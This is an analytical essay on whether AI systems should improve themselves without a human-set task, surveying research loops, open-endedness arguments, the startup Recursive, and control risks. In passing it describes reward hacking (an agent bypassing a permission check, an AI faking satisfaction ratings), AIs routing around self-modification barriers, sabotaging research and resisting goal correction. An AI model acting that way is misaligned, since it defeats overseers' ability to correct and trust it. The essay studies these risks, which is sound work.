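# Should an AI be allowed to improve itself without a task set by humans?

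## What it means to improve without a set task

An AI system improves itself when it changes its own weights, training data or surrounding software to become more capable. Engineers usually give this work a specific target, such as a test score or a class of errors that users complain about. They can also tell the system simply to get better, in which case it must work out for itself what counts as better. Whether to allow that, and on what conditions, depends on details that the term "self-improving AI" tends to obscure.

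The idea predates any machine that could attempt it. Good (1965), a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected such machines to design all their successors and wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

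### The parts that can change

A present-day AI system is built around a language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output fits its training examples or scores well. A system can therefore change itself by running more training, and it can also write or select the data used to train its next set of weights.

The harness is the software around a model (prompts, tools, memory) that turns it into an agent. An agent acts, observes the result and acts again, while a model without a harness only answers. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out that people can read and edit a harness from outside, and that the agent can edit it too. Changes to the model's weights are much harder to read because they appear only as changes in a large set of numbers.

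Researchers have built systems that work on each of these parts. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In SEAL, a model writes its own training material, trains on it, and uses the updated model's performance as a reward for learning to write better material. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent edits its own program, and an archive keeps the versions that have been through testing. Other systems revise only stored notes or reusable written procedures, leaving the weights and the program unchanged.

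It matters how long a change lasts. If an agent rereads its draft and fixes a mistake, it improves that answer, but the improvement disappears with the conversation. If the agent rewrites its memory tool, the new version is still there the next day, and later changes may build on it.

### One round of improvement

Suppose an agent keeps failing at long jobs because it loses track of the early steps. It proposes a change, such as a new way of summarising its history, and tests it on twenty practice jobs. The changed version completes fourteen, while the old version completed eleven. The new version replaces the old one, and the agent looks for the next weakness.

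Zhou and colleagues write this loop as three functions. P takes the current system, A(t), and produces a candidate. F inspects or runs the candidate and attaches feedback to it, which might be a score, a list of passed and failed tests or a written criticism. R takes the current system together with the candidate and its feedback, and determines what to keep:

A(t+1) = R( A(t), F( P( A(t) ) ) )

The next round starts from A(t+1), but the formula doesn't guarantee that A(t+1) is better than A(t). Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) divide a round in much the same way in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, and they state that an accepted change need not improve either capability or safety.

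"Better" inside the loop means whatever the feedback rewards. That feedback often comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score an AI system. A system can raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, gets a high score for finishing the task, and, because of that score, stores the workaround as a skill for later use.

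### Goal, judgement and permission

A self-improvement loop requires three decisions: what the system should get better at, whether a new version counts as better, and whether that version may replace the current one. A system can be allowed to make one of these decisions but not the others, though discussions of "autonomous" AI tend to treat all three as one.

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a research environment for testing how well agents improve a model. A person sets the benchmark, the kinds of change the agent may make and a budget for computing services. Within those limits, the agent generates data, trains the model, reads through the failures, revises the harness and chooses which version to submit. A separate service then scores that version. The agent does almost all of the work, but a person has chosen the target. That would still be true if the agent worked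 for a month with no human involvement.

The reverse is also possible, where the agent chooses the goal and people judge the result and give permission. An agent might conclude that it is weak at reading contracts, prepare a version that reads them better, and wait while an engineer tests the new version and approves or rejects it. Requiring the engineer's approval is a form of human sign-off, which means that a named person or body must approve a goal, a training run or a new version before it goes ahead. People can also sign off on the goal itself, but this gives them less control than choosing the goal, because they see only the options the agent has put forward.

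Permission can also require very little. In the *RSI-Env* experiments of Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), a controller program that the agent cannot tamper with registers any new version that is valid and runs. The controller measures ability separately and does not block changes that make the system worse.

The research literature has better terms for how changes are judged and permitted than for who chooses the goal. Zhou and colleagues classify methods by nine design settings, including who forms a change, where the feedback comes from and what the criterion for acceptance is, but not who picked the goal. Chen and colleagues ask whether a person reviews every change, audits the outcomes or is absent, and they acknowledge that their scheme takes the objective as given. Even their term "open-ended", which they reserve for systems that alter the criteria or machinery of improvement, concerns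 judgement. A system can pick its own direction and still be unable to change how it is judged. A policy written in these terms could regulate the checking of changes in detail without addressing who decided what the changes were for.

Self-improvement is task-anchored when it aims at a task, test or score that a person has fixed in advance. It is open-ended when the system chooses what to get better at and no person has named a task or test.

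### One agent, three instructions

An agent that may retrain its own model and rewrite its own harness could be given a different sentence at the top of its instructions while everything else stays the same. Qu and colleagues compared three instructions of roughly this kind, and their wording helps show who makes the decisions.

When a person tells an agent to raise its score on a particular test, the person has settled the goal and, by naming the test, most of the judgement about what counts as improvement. The agent has to work out the method, which means finding out which problems it fails and why, and then choosing between new training data, different prompts and better tools. It does not need a view on whether the test is worth doing well on. The obvious risk is that it will learn the test and not the skill, so Qu and colleagues forbade their agent to train on benchmark material or to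 tailor its harness to known questions.

The instruction "get better at reasoning" gives an agent a direction but no measure of progress. Reasoning might mean making long mathematical deductions, noticing that a question lacks a necessary fact, or catching one's own mistakes, and improving at one of these need not help with another. The agent must choose a meaning, write problems that test for it, and decide whether higher scores on those problems reflect real improvement. It therefore sets part of the goal and does much of the judging, even though the instruction mentions only the goal. A person can keep some of these decisions without naming a test. Qu and colleagues, for example, listed the abilities they meant, such as planning multi-step deductions and verifying conclusions, and ruled out longer answers as an aim.

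An agent told only to "get better" must also choose what to get better at. It has to survey its own abilities, guess where it can improve and decide which trade-offs to accept. For example, it may have to decide whether much better mathematics is worth slightly worse recall of facts, without being told how to weigh one against the other. It may also have to decide when to stop. In the version that Qu and colleagues used, the agent could end the run by reporting that it saw no further change worth making.

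Even this last instruction came with many constraints. The agent had to preserve its existing abilities, keep a journal of its experiments and stay away from the hidden tests, and it had at most thirty hours. It could not reach the scoring system or the record of versions. An agent can have constraints without having a set task, and most of what people find alarming or reassuring about a particular set-up probably lies in those constraints.

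Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* that no system is open-ended in an absolute sense, because its design and standing instructions always limit the goals it will produce. They let a language model set its own tasks, and it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising perfect and square numbers. These are stock exercises in the text that such models learn from. The model was tiny by current standards and had no training in choosing tasks, so one should not expect a frontier system to choose such dull ones. But when nobody names a goal, a frontier system's choice still seems to depend on preferences it picked up in training, and its developers may not know what those are.

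### Recursive self-improvement and automated AI research

In recursive self-improvement, each improved version of an AI carries out the next round of improvement. Gains may compound, because a version that is better at research may find the next improvement sooner. If a fixed outside model makes all the changes, the process is not recursive, however much the target improves, because the model making the changes does not improve.

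The term "recursive self-improvement" has several meanings. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some leading companies apply it to any case where AI feeds into the improvement of models, and others only to AI that does the work fully autonomously. Fortune quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who notes that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, which would count in the loose sense. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term strictly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak recursive self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing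 returns, and the strong kind, which improves the ability to improve. The meaning of "self" is also unclear, because a model that helps to train a separate successor has not obviously improved itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what precisely the word refers to.

None of these definitions depends on who chose the goal. A recursive loop can be task-anchored throughout, with each version giving the next the job of raising the same score. Open-ended self-improvement also need not be recursive. An agent told to get better might make one change of its own choosing and stop, so that no change builds on an earlier one.

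Automated AI research is broader still, covering AI systems that do the research and engineering behind new AI systems, whether or not they improve themselves. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The same essay compares the stages of delegation to an employee's career, which starts with requests like fixing a broken export button, moves on to finding out why a network slows down under load, and eventually reaches deciding what the team should build next quarter. Automated research can take place at any of these stages. Open-ended self-improvement belongs at the last stage, where the AI decides what to work on, but it differs from the employee's case because the AI is proposing changes to itself.

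### Three versions of the question

A developer has to decide which loops to run and which of the three decisions people should keep. The options are to forbid self-improvement, allow only vetted forms, or learn to trust a system's own reasoning about the safety of what it builds. They have not changed much since Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, set them out in an interview for Creighton's *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (2019). Kumar did not want to forbid self-improvement, but he doubted that vetting was an easy compromise, because telling safe changes from unsafe ones might take as much understanding as solving the whole problem. Company policies now often tie the choice to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards.

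A legislator has a harder drafting problem, because a law must describe from the outside what it permits. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A law against recursion would not cover an agent that picks its own goal and changes itself once. Banning self-chosen goals instead would still allow a very fast recursive loop aimed at a benchmark. A law could also require oversight without prohibiting anything, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how much AI research is done by AI systems, leaves whether and how to impose such requirements to future work.

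The remaining version of the question is what a model should do unasked. An agent halfway through repairing a customer's website might notice that it could edit its own memory file to do such jobs better in future, with no instructions about whether to improve itself. A permission procedure will not help if the agent does not use it, so the outcome depends on alignment, which is how closely a system's aims and conduct match what its developers intend. The answer for models may also differ from the answer for developers. A company could, without contradiction, approve an open-ended self-improvement run in a sealed environment and want the same model never to start one while doing a job for someone else.

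## The argument for letting an AI choose what to improve

The theoretical case for open-ended self-improvement rests on an idea about search from a 2015 book by the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. They argued that aiming straight at a very ambitious goal is often a poor way to reach it, because the steps that lead there may look nothing like the goal. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues drew on that idea to define open-endedness formally and argued that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. One of them, Tim Rocktäschel, has since co-founded Recursive, a company that aims to build AI on the same principle.

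### How a fixed objective can mislead

Suppose a robot is in a maze with the exit just behind the wall in front of it, but the only route there starts in the opposite direction. A learning program scores each attempt by how close the robot finishes to the exit, keeps the best-scoring behaviours and makes small changes to them. Pressing against the wall scores much better than turning round and starting down the correct corridor, so the program discards the turn, and the search can stay stuck at the wall almost indefinitely. Researchers call such an objective deceptive because the score gets worse along the path that leads to success.

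Stanley and Lehman proposed rewarding novelty instead. A robot gets credit for ending up somewhere no earlier robot has been, so once many robots have pressed against the wall, doing so again gets no credit. Eventually one tries the corridor behind it, another gets a little further, and a later one reaches the exit, which counts as just another new place. Stanley and Lehman call the intermediate discoveries stepping stones. A maze has a limited number of places to visit, but in a larger space almost everything new is worthless. For example, a program can keep printing different random strings. So they also wanted a sense of what is interesting to guide the search.

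POET, a system from 2019, shows the effect in practice. As Hughes and colleagues describe it, the system trains a population of simulated agents, each paired with its own terrain. It gradually alters the terrains and occasionally moves an agent to a different one, where a skill the agent learned on the first terrain may be the one it needs. Agents trained this way eventually solved terrains that agents trained directly on them could not. But POET had generated those terrains itself during the run, so the result is good evidence that stepping stones exist and much weaker evidence that the method would reach a terrain chosen in advance.

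The argument also applies to only some of the decisions in a self-improvement loop. It supports loosening the goal and keeping some low-scoring versions in case they lead to better ones, but it doesn't support putting those versions into service. Even if an archive keeps many unpromising versions, a person can still decide which one, if any, replaces the system in use.

Fixed scores can also fail through reward hacking, a more familiar problem. *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts a cautionary tale from Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, about an AI told to raise a customer satisfaction score. The quickest method is to build a million bots that phone the service line and leave top ratings. When the instructions require real customers, the AI hands out a $1,000 gift certificate for every call. The score rises without serving its purpose,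 which differs from the maze, where progress toward the goal lowers the score. Letting the AI choose its own goal might help with the maze, but it is hard to see how it would prevent reward hacking, since the AI would still need some sign of progress and could game that too.

### What counts as open-ended

"Interesting" is a slippery word to build a research programme on, and Hughes and colleagues try to pin it down by looking at a system's outputs through the eyes of an observer who is trying to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs, and E for the average over any randomness. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

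Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Their informal example is a research student reading another laboratory's papers. Suppose that after ten papers the student's guess about paper 20 would be off by 5 on some scale, and the guess about paper 40 by 8. If there is always a later paper that would surprise the student more, the work is novel. After the student reads five more papers, the error on paper 20 falls to 3. If further reading always helps in this way, the work is learnable.

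A television showing static fails the first condition because the viewer soon learns that every pixel is random, and after that nothing on the screen is more surprising than what came before. A television that keeps switching to an arbitrary new channel fails the second, because the channels already seen don't help the viewer predict the next one.

The definition still relies on a value judgement about what is interesting, because someone has to choose the observer and what counts as an error. A student reading a paper, for example, ignores the font and attends to the method. The same aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and familiar to an alien with a vast knowledge of aerospace.

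The definition of open-endedness used by Hughes and colleagues also doesn't specify who chooses the goal. They count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat the best human players, as open-ended. Its successive versions kept surprising experts, who improved by studying them. But people had invented the game and defined winning, so AlphaGo's improvement was task-anchored throughout. A proof that superhuman AI must be open-ended in this sense would therefore not show that it must choose its own goals.

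### Whether superhuman AI needs it

A superhuman AI, meaning one that performs a wide range of tasks better than any person can, must find solutions that nobody has shown it. Hughes and colleagues argue that training on a fixed collection of human writing won't keep producing such solutions, because an observer who has learned the patterns in the collection will eventually find nothing new in the output. People couldn't assemble a better collection that teaches discovery either, because they seldom record how ideas developed, and what counts as new depends on what has already been found. The system must therefore keep making its own discoveries by forming hypotheses, testing them against evidence and building on the results, as scientists do.

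This argument seems right that new solutions are needed, but its conclusion goes further than its premises support. An AI that overtook people at every task and then stopped improving would still be superhuman. Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only for a time. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Perhaps a system needs to be open-ended only for long enough to become superhuman.

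Learnability is an odder requirement, because an AI could be superhuman without it. At some point, an average Go player can no longer learn anything from AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero because its style has become too strange to copy, but that doesn't make AlphaZero play any worse. It is still sensible to demand learnability of a superhuman AI, since people need it to benefit from the AI's discoveries and oversee its work.

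The paper also predicted in 2024 that improvement from scaling up training on passively collected data would soon plateau. Models have kept improving quickly, but developers have also added a great deal of practice on problems whose answers a program can check, much of it aimed at targets people had set. The prediction about passive data alone has therefore not been cleanly tested.

### Running out of data, tasks and imagination

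A more practical argument starts from shortages of training text and tasks. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 projection that high-quality human text for training may soon run out. Tasks are also scarce, because people have to write each benchmark and a strong model may solve it within months. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) explains that an open-ended algorithm looks for harder and harder problems by itself and learns from each one.

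The shortage of training data is a poor reason to let an AI choose its own goal, because an AI can generate its own training material while people still set the test it has to pass. AlphaGo, for example, generated training games by playing against itself under the fixed rules of Go.

Nobody can write a test for an ability that nobody has thought of. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, Rocktäschel borrows the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with or use. Beyond that point, people would be choosing research targets from only the part of human knowledge they happened to know.

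Still, a broad target can lead an AI to develop abilities that no one listed. For example, AlphaGo found winning moves that professionals would hardly ever have played. The argument is strongest where people cannot state even a broad target, as in young sciences where finding a good question is most of the work. But if people can no longer keep up with what is known, they will also struggle to tell whether the AI chose a good question.

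### Jeff Clune's reasons for going ahead

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and another co-founder of Recursive, has worked on such algorithms for years. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he calls the dangers of superintelligence tremendous and admits he has lost sleep over them. He adds that open-ended algorithms carry their own risks because they are creative and can surprise their makers. He has also published on this tension between control and creativity. He continues this work because he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, thinks self-improving AI is inevitable, and thinks the same methods can make AI safer.

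The benefits Clune has in mind are cures for all diseases, material abundance that spares the natural world, and nearly free personal education for everyone. If superintelligence could deliver even part of this, people would die because of a delay. But Clune doesn't quantify the benefits or the risks, and these benefits would come from superintelligence however people arrived at it. The case for self-chosen goals rests only on the extra benefit over an AI that people assign to work on leukaemia or Alzheimer's disease. That extra benefit could be large if the cure depends on a stepping stone that no medical funder would think to pay for.

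However, Clune's list consists of specific goals, and a search without a fixed objective allows much less control over where it ends up. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system set to explore all of mathematics or all proteins may end up producing obscure theorems and useless proteins. They wrote that steering such a system towards a chosen objective without losing its open-endedness was an unsolved problem.

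The claim that self-improving AI is inevitable is a much weaker argument. It is a reasonable basis for Clune's own choice of work, since if someone will build the technology anyway, it is better for careful people to be among the builders. But a government deciding what to permit also has to consider how soon the technology arrives and how prepared people are. Doctors ration antibiotics for similar reasons, even though drug-resistant bacteria are probably inevitable. Another well-funded laboratory may also bring the date forward, a drawback that Clune's essay omits. And even if some form of self-improving AI is bound to arrive, people could still choose its goals.

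Lichtenberg reports Socher's reasons for thinking restraint would fail: other countries will not slow down until they are ahead, a pause for everyone mainly protects whoever leads, and a real ban would require totalitarian surveillance. The first two points deserve weight. The third is hard to reconcile with Socher's reassurance, in the same conversation, that self-improvement cannot run away because it still needs computing power. Recursive's deal with Amazon's cloud business, announced in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, suggests how much computing power it needs. Projects of that size are fairly easy to find, and inspecting them would not require watching everybody. Small experiments on a single machine would be far harder to police.

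Clune's safety argument has the best evidence, but that evidence supports a narrower claim than he needs. He points to Rainbow Teaming, which uses evolutionary search to find many different prompts that draw harmful output from a language model, so that developers can train the model to resist them. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that the method has helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. But people chose what Rainbow Teaming looks for, so a company can use it to test a model without letting any model decide how to improve itself.

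### What Recursive is trying to build

Recursive presents its plan as an extension of how evolution works. Biological and cultural evolution both build up a collection of different discoveries, each building on earlier ones, and the company wants AI to do AI research in the same way. It plans to start with AI that improves AI, then move on to other sciences. The company came out of secrecy in May 2026, valued at $4.65 billion. Schlak reports that the founders want an AI that poses its own research questions. Schlak also reports that in July 2026 Clune gave self-improving AI about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and 50% within five.

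In NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*, Socher reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which the AI comes up with the ideas, implements them and validates the results. He regards asking one AI to improve another as mere improvement. His definition leaves open who decides what the ideas are for. At present, the company largely does. Lichtenberg reports that Socher said "We define the rewards, we define the environments" at a Fortune conference in December 2026, and gave this as a reason to think the technology is under control.

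Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, runs the experiment, checks the result for reward hacking and uses what it learned to pick the next experiment, all "for a target objective". The company chose three benchmarks with clear measures. In one, a small language model trains for five minutes on a single chip and is scored on how well it predicts text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. Dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had brought the figure down to 0.9372, and Recursive's system reached 0.9109. The system also cut the time needed to train another small model to a set standard from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. On a test of low-level chip code, it raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is the estimated best the hardware allows.

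In October 2026 the company followed this with Flint, a coding model that runs on a laptop. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* credits the research system, now named the Eureka Machine, with contributing to nearly every part of the work, and reports leading results on "our target benchmarks" in under four months. To shrink the finished model, the Eureka Machine went against common practice and stored the output layer at four bits per weight. It then recovered accuracy by training the compressed model on its own earlier answers. The final version scored within 0.7 points of the uncompressed one.

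### The success of fixed targets

Flint therefore offers awkward support for open-endedness. A company founded on the idea has made its visible progress by giving a system fixed targets and letting it choose the method, which was enough to produce surprises. AlphaGo also surprised people while pursuing a fixed target, on a larger scale. If fixed targets can achieve this much, we need experiments to find out whether an AI must choose its own, and the maze cannot settle the question.

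Defenders can reply that these targets could be reached by small steps. In shaving 2.2 seconds off a training run, each small gain points towards the next, and the deception argument predicts trouble only where small gains stop doing so. Socher (2026), in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a talk with the same title as the company's post, likewise separates short optimisation runs from research systems that genuinely improve themselves. The reply is fair, but it means that the company's results so far provide no evidence for the theory.

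Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, doubts that today's models could use the freedom to choose what to improve. He told Schlak in June 2026 that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, but that the main problem is verification. An AI that cannot tell whether its last change helped may stall after one round, no matter who chose what to improve.

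A fair test would give two copies of the same agent the same computing budget, tell one to raise a score, let the other choose its own aims, and compare them on problems that neither has seen. Some existing systems fall between these two conditions. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, still scores the versions in its archive on coding benchmarks. The experimenters would need to set the length of the run beforehand. Intermediate discoveries often prove useful only late, if they ever do, so a short run favours the agent with the fixed target. If the length is left open, a believer in open-endedness can answer any disappointing result by asking for more time.

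## The argument that self-chosen improvement escapes control

Some researchers who argue for open-ended AI have also explained why it may be hard to control. Other theorists argue that an AI with nearly any goal has a reason to make itself more capable, and that small errors build up as each version produces the next. Some of these arguments apply equally to an AI trying to do well on a test that people set, although people often present them all together as a case against self-chosen goals.

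### Control and creativity

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes three things that can differ in an open-ended search: the experimenter's ideal objective, such as an AI that is both intelligent and harmless; the explicit incentives that drive the search, such as a reward for novelty; and the incentives of the agents it produces. When engineers train a program to sort images, the explicit incentive is accuracy, which is very close to what they want. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to something good.

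Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which rewards survival and reproduction but produced people who use contraception and who, in rich countries, die of obesity more often than of hunger. They don't regard this as simply a failure, because they think nearly everything of moral worth in human life came from breaking away from evolution's incentive. But humans are the product of evolution, whereas people running an open-ended AI would be in evolution's position, and the AI could break away from the incentives they gave it.

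The evidence from breeding and ecology is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia badly damaged ecosystems and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve. One difference is that the breeders chose which foxes would reproduce in every generation, while nobody could do the same with the toads after their release. This suggests that control depends more on keeping the power to select than on predicting the outcome.

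Ecoffet and colleagues propose several safeguards that rely on people's power to intervene. People could choose which agents continue, change the incentives during a run, or stop an agent before it does harm. A model trained on human preferences might make some of these choices, since asking people every time would be very expensive. Ecoffet and colleagues also call for automatic ways of interpreting unfamiliar designs, and for search methods that never try out a catastrophic candidate. In one benchmark they suggest, a program must discover as many behaviours as it can without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. But they admit to offering "few confident recommendations".

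In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that open-ended AI is unpredictable by definition. They start from the novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues, which requires that there is always a later output that an observer would predict less well. For common measures of error, a larger error means that the observer gave the actual output a lower probability, so any future output will be followed by one that was even less expected. If the system makes scientific discoveries and one of them is the recipe for a dangerous virus, nobody can count on predicting it.

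The derivation is correct, but an unexpected output is not necessarily dangerous. AlphaGo meets the same definition, and a spectator who could not guess its next move could still be confident that the move would be legal and probably strong. Sheth and colleagues say something similar about ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward gives people some idea of what the system will do. People lose that information when an AI chooses its own goals. This seems to be a real disadvantage of having no set task, though people can still forbid particular actions without predicting which ones the AI would otherwise take.

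Sheth and colleagues therefore propose a few fixed rules, along with human monitors who can filter out unsafe outputs. Automated monitors that are cheap to run could check every output and pass doubtful cases to more expensive ones. Developers could keep exploration within a set distance of behaviour known to be safe, and limit the complexity of outputs to what people can understand. They would also have to repeat alignment training and safety tests, because one version passing a test may be weak evidence that later versions are safe.

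These measures involve what the paper describes as a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety. Keeping a search close to familiar behaviour would rule out some of the stepping stones that were the reason for making it open-ended. The paper acknowledges the objections that such limits could hold back a field whose systems are still too weak to do much harm, or that trying to control these systems is futile. The first objection is weaker for self-improvement than for, say, a program that designs game levels, because a self-improving system may not stay weak.

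### Why almost any goal favours self-improvement

An AI might also decide to improve itself when nobody asked it to. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems pursuing goals will tend to improve themselves unless something counteracts this. His usual example was a robot built to win chess games. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, it will play better in every later game, so the change does a lot to help it win even though its designers only mentioned chess.

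Blocking self-improvement might not work. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the same argument, Omohundro says that a capable system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If it could not edit its own code, it might build another agent to do the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and modify the new layer. He thought that preventing self-improvement was hopeless and that people should try to make it turn out well.

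Setting a task offers no protection, because the argument applies even to an AI told to win at chess. The argument assumes a system that plans towards lasting goals, which only roughly describes today's language models. It also leaves open how strong the tendency to self-improve would be in a given case. An AI with a report due in an hour gains little from redesigning itself, but one told to cure a disease over ten years might gain a great deal.

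Omohundro also noted that subtly changing the robot's goals would be very bad judged by its present goals, since the robot might then act against them indefinitely. He expected AI systems to avoid this by studying themselves carefully before changing anything.

### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable AI threatens its less capable predecessor for the same reasons that it threatens people. He thinks this could be enough to stop AIs from improving themselves. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how an AI would act, without assuming that it has feelings.

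Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The new AI may take its maker apart for the metal. Giving the new AI the same goal doesn't help if each is rewarded only for the clips it makes itself, because they then compete. Even if both share a single reward, they may learn different things from it. An AI rewarded for making clips by bending wire might come to value bending, while its successor finds casting quicker and comes to value that instead. The successor makes more clips but fails by the first AI's standard. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Salib cites a real case in which an AI rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys, and kept collecting them even when it had far more than it needed.

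Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. The AI stops and waits if it recognises the danger before it can solve alignment. Otherwise it has no reason to stop. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest, because most people can follow the argument, while very few can advance the state of the art in AI and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is left to the AIs.

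This requires the AI to have lasting goals, foresee how a change would affect them, and judge the change by its current goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved that perfectly rational agents of this kind make only harmless modifications. They also showed that an agent that ignores how a change will affect its later behaviour may damage itself by accident. An agent that judges the future by whatever goals it will have then has an incentive to adopt goals that are trivial to satisfy. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with "return 1", which gives it a perfect score forever without winning a game.

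Real systems are not perfectly rational, and even a small departure can matter. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices may fall short of the best available by some small amount ε. These agents also discount the future, so that value one step ahead counts for only γ times as much as value now. A change that will ruin the agent's behaviour much later then looks almost free today, and may fall within the permitted error. The loss after t steps can be as large as

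min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1−γ) )

where the second term is the most value the agent could ever obtain. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10, and the possible loss grows from 0.01 at the first step to the full 10 by step 67. By contrast, if an agent optimises perfectly but its goal is wrong by 0.01, the loss cannot exceed 0.2 however long it runs. These are worst cases, for agents that can change anything about themselves and that no human corrects. They still show that an AI could recognise Salib's danger in principle and accept it anyway, one apparently negligible risk at a time.

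For the argument to hold, the improvement must also put the AI's goals at risk. Faster chips, a better search tool or a larger memory would probably not change those goals, and a long series of such improvements could add up to a much more capable system. Salib accepts that improving hardware is fairly safe, though he thinks a very large increase in speed might alter an AI's priorities. An AI may even have a reason to change its goals on purpose. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that doing so could help it cooperate or bargain.

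The most important condition of Salib's argument is that the AI itself makes the choice. Salib excludes tool-like systems that people use to improve AI, as well as cases where people go ahead with improving AI themselves. These exclusions cover much of the present work. Recursive's research system, for example, pursues targets that the company sets, and its willingness to improve itself hardly matters. Salib's argument applies better to an AI deciding unprompted whether to edit itself than to a laboratory deciding whether to run a self-improvement loop.

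Even if all the conditions held, there would still be risks. Salib suggests that AIs opposed to more capable successors might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code, which would itself be a loss of control. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that protects its goals will also resist designers who try to correct those goals. An AI that works out how to align its successors will align them with its own goals, which may not be the goals people wanted.

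### Errors that build up over generations

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, asked whether self-improving systems would still behave as intended after many generations. If each generation keeps the intended goals with probability 0.99, the probability that every generation has kept them falls below one half by generation 69 and to about 0.37 (0.99^100) by generation 100.

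Checks help a great deal. If a check catches nine failures in ten, and developers discard the failed version and try again, a failure gets through about once in 1,000 generations. The probability that none gets through in 100 generations is then 0.999^100, or about 0.90. After 1,000 generations it is back to 0.37. This check therefore allows about ten times as many generations for the same risk, but a fast loop could use them up quickly.

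These figures assume that generations are independent, so that the chance of a failure, and the chance of catching it, stay the same whatever happened before. If generations are not independent, the probability of success could be higher or lower. For example, if the only danger is a single design flaw with a 1% chance of being present from the start, all 100 generations succeed or fail together, and the probability of success is 0.99.

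Self-improvement can also cause one failure to make later failures more likely. Gong and colleagues warn that an evaluator's blind spots may grow if the loop revises it using outputs it selected earlier. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that a revised system may relax its own criteria for accepting changes, so a guarantee proved for one version needs checking again for the next. If the check catches nine failures in ten for 50 generations but only five in ten for the next 50, the probability of success drops from 0.90 to about 0.74.

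The calculation also treats goals as either kept or lost, but they might change gradually. If each version only has to keep 99% of its predecessor's safety score, almost two thirds of the original score could disappear over 100 rounds without any single step looking serious. *SAHOO* (2026) therefore proposes measuring drift from the first model rather than the previous one. Some evidence supports this worry. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), models became less safe over successive rounds of training on their own outputs, although the first outputs they trained on were safe. The experiments covered only two model families, and the cause is still unclear.

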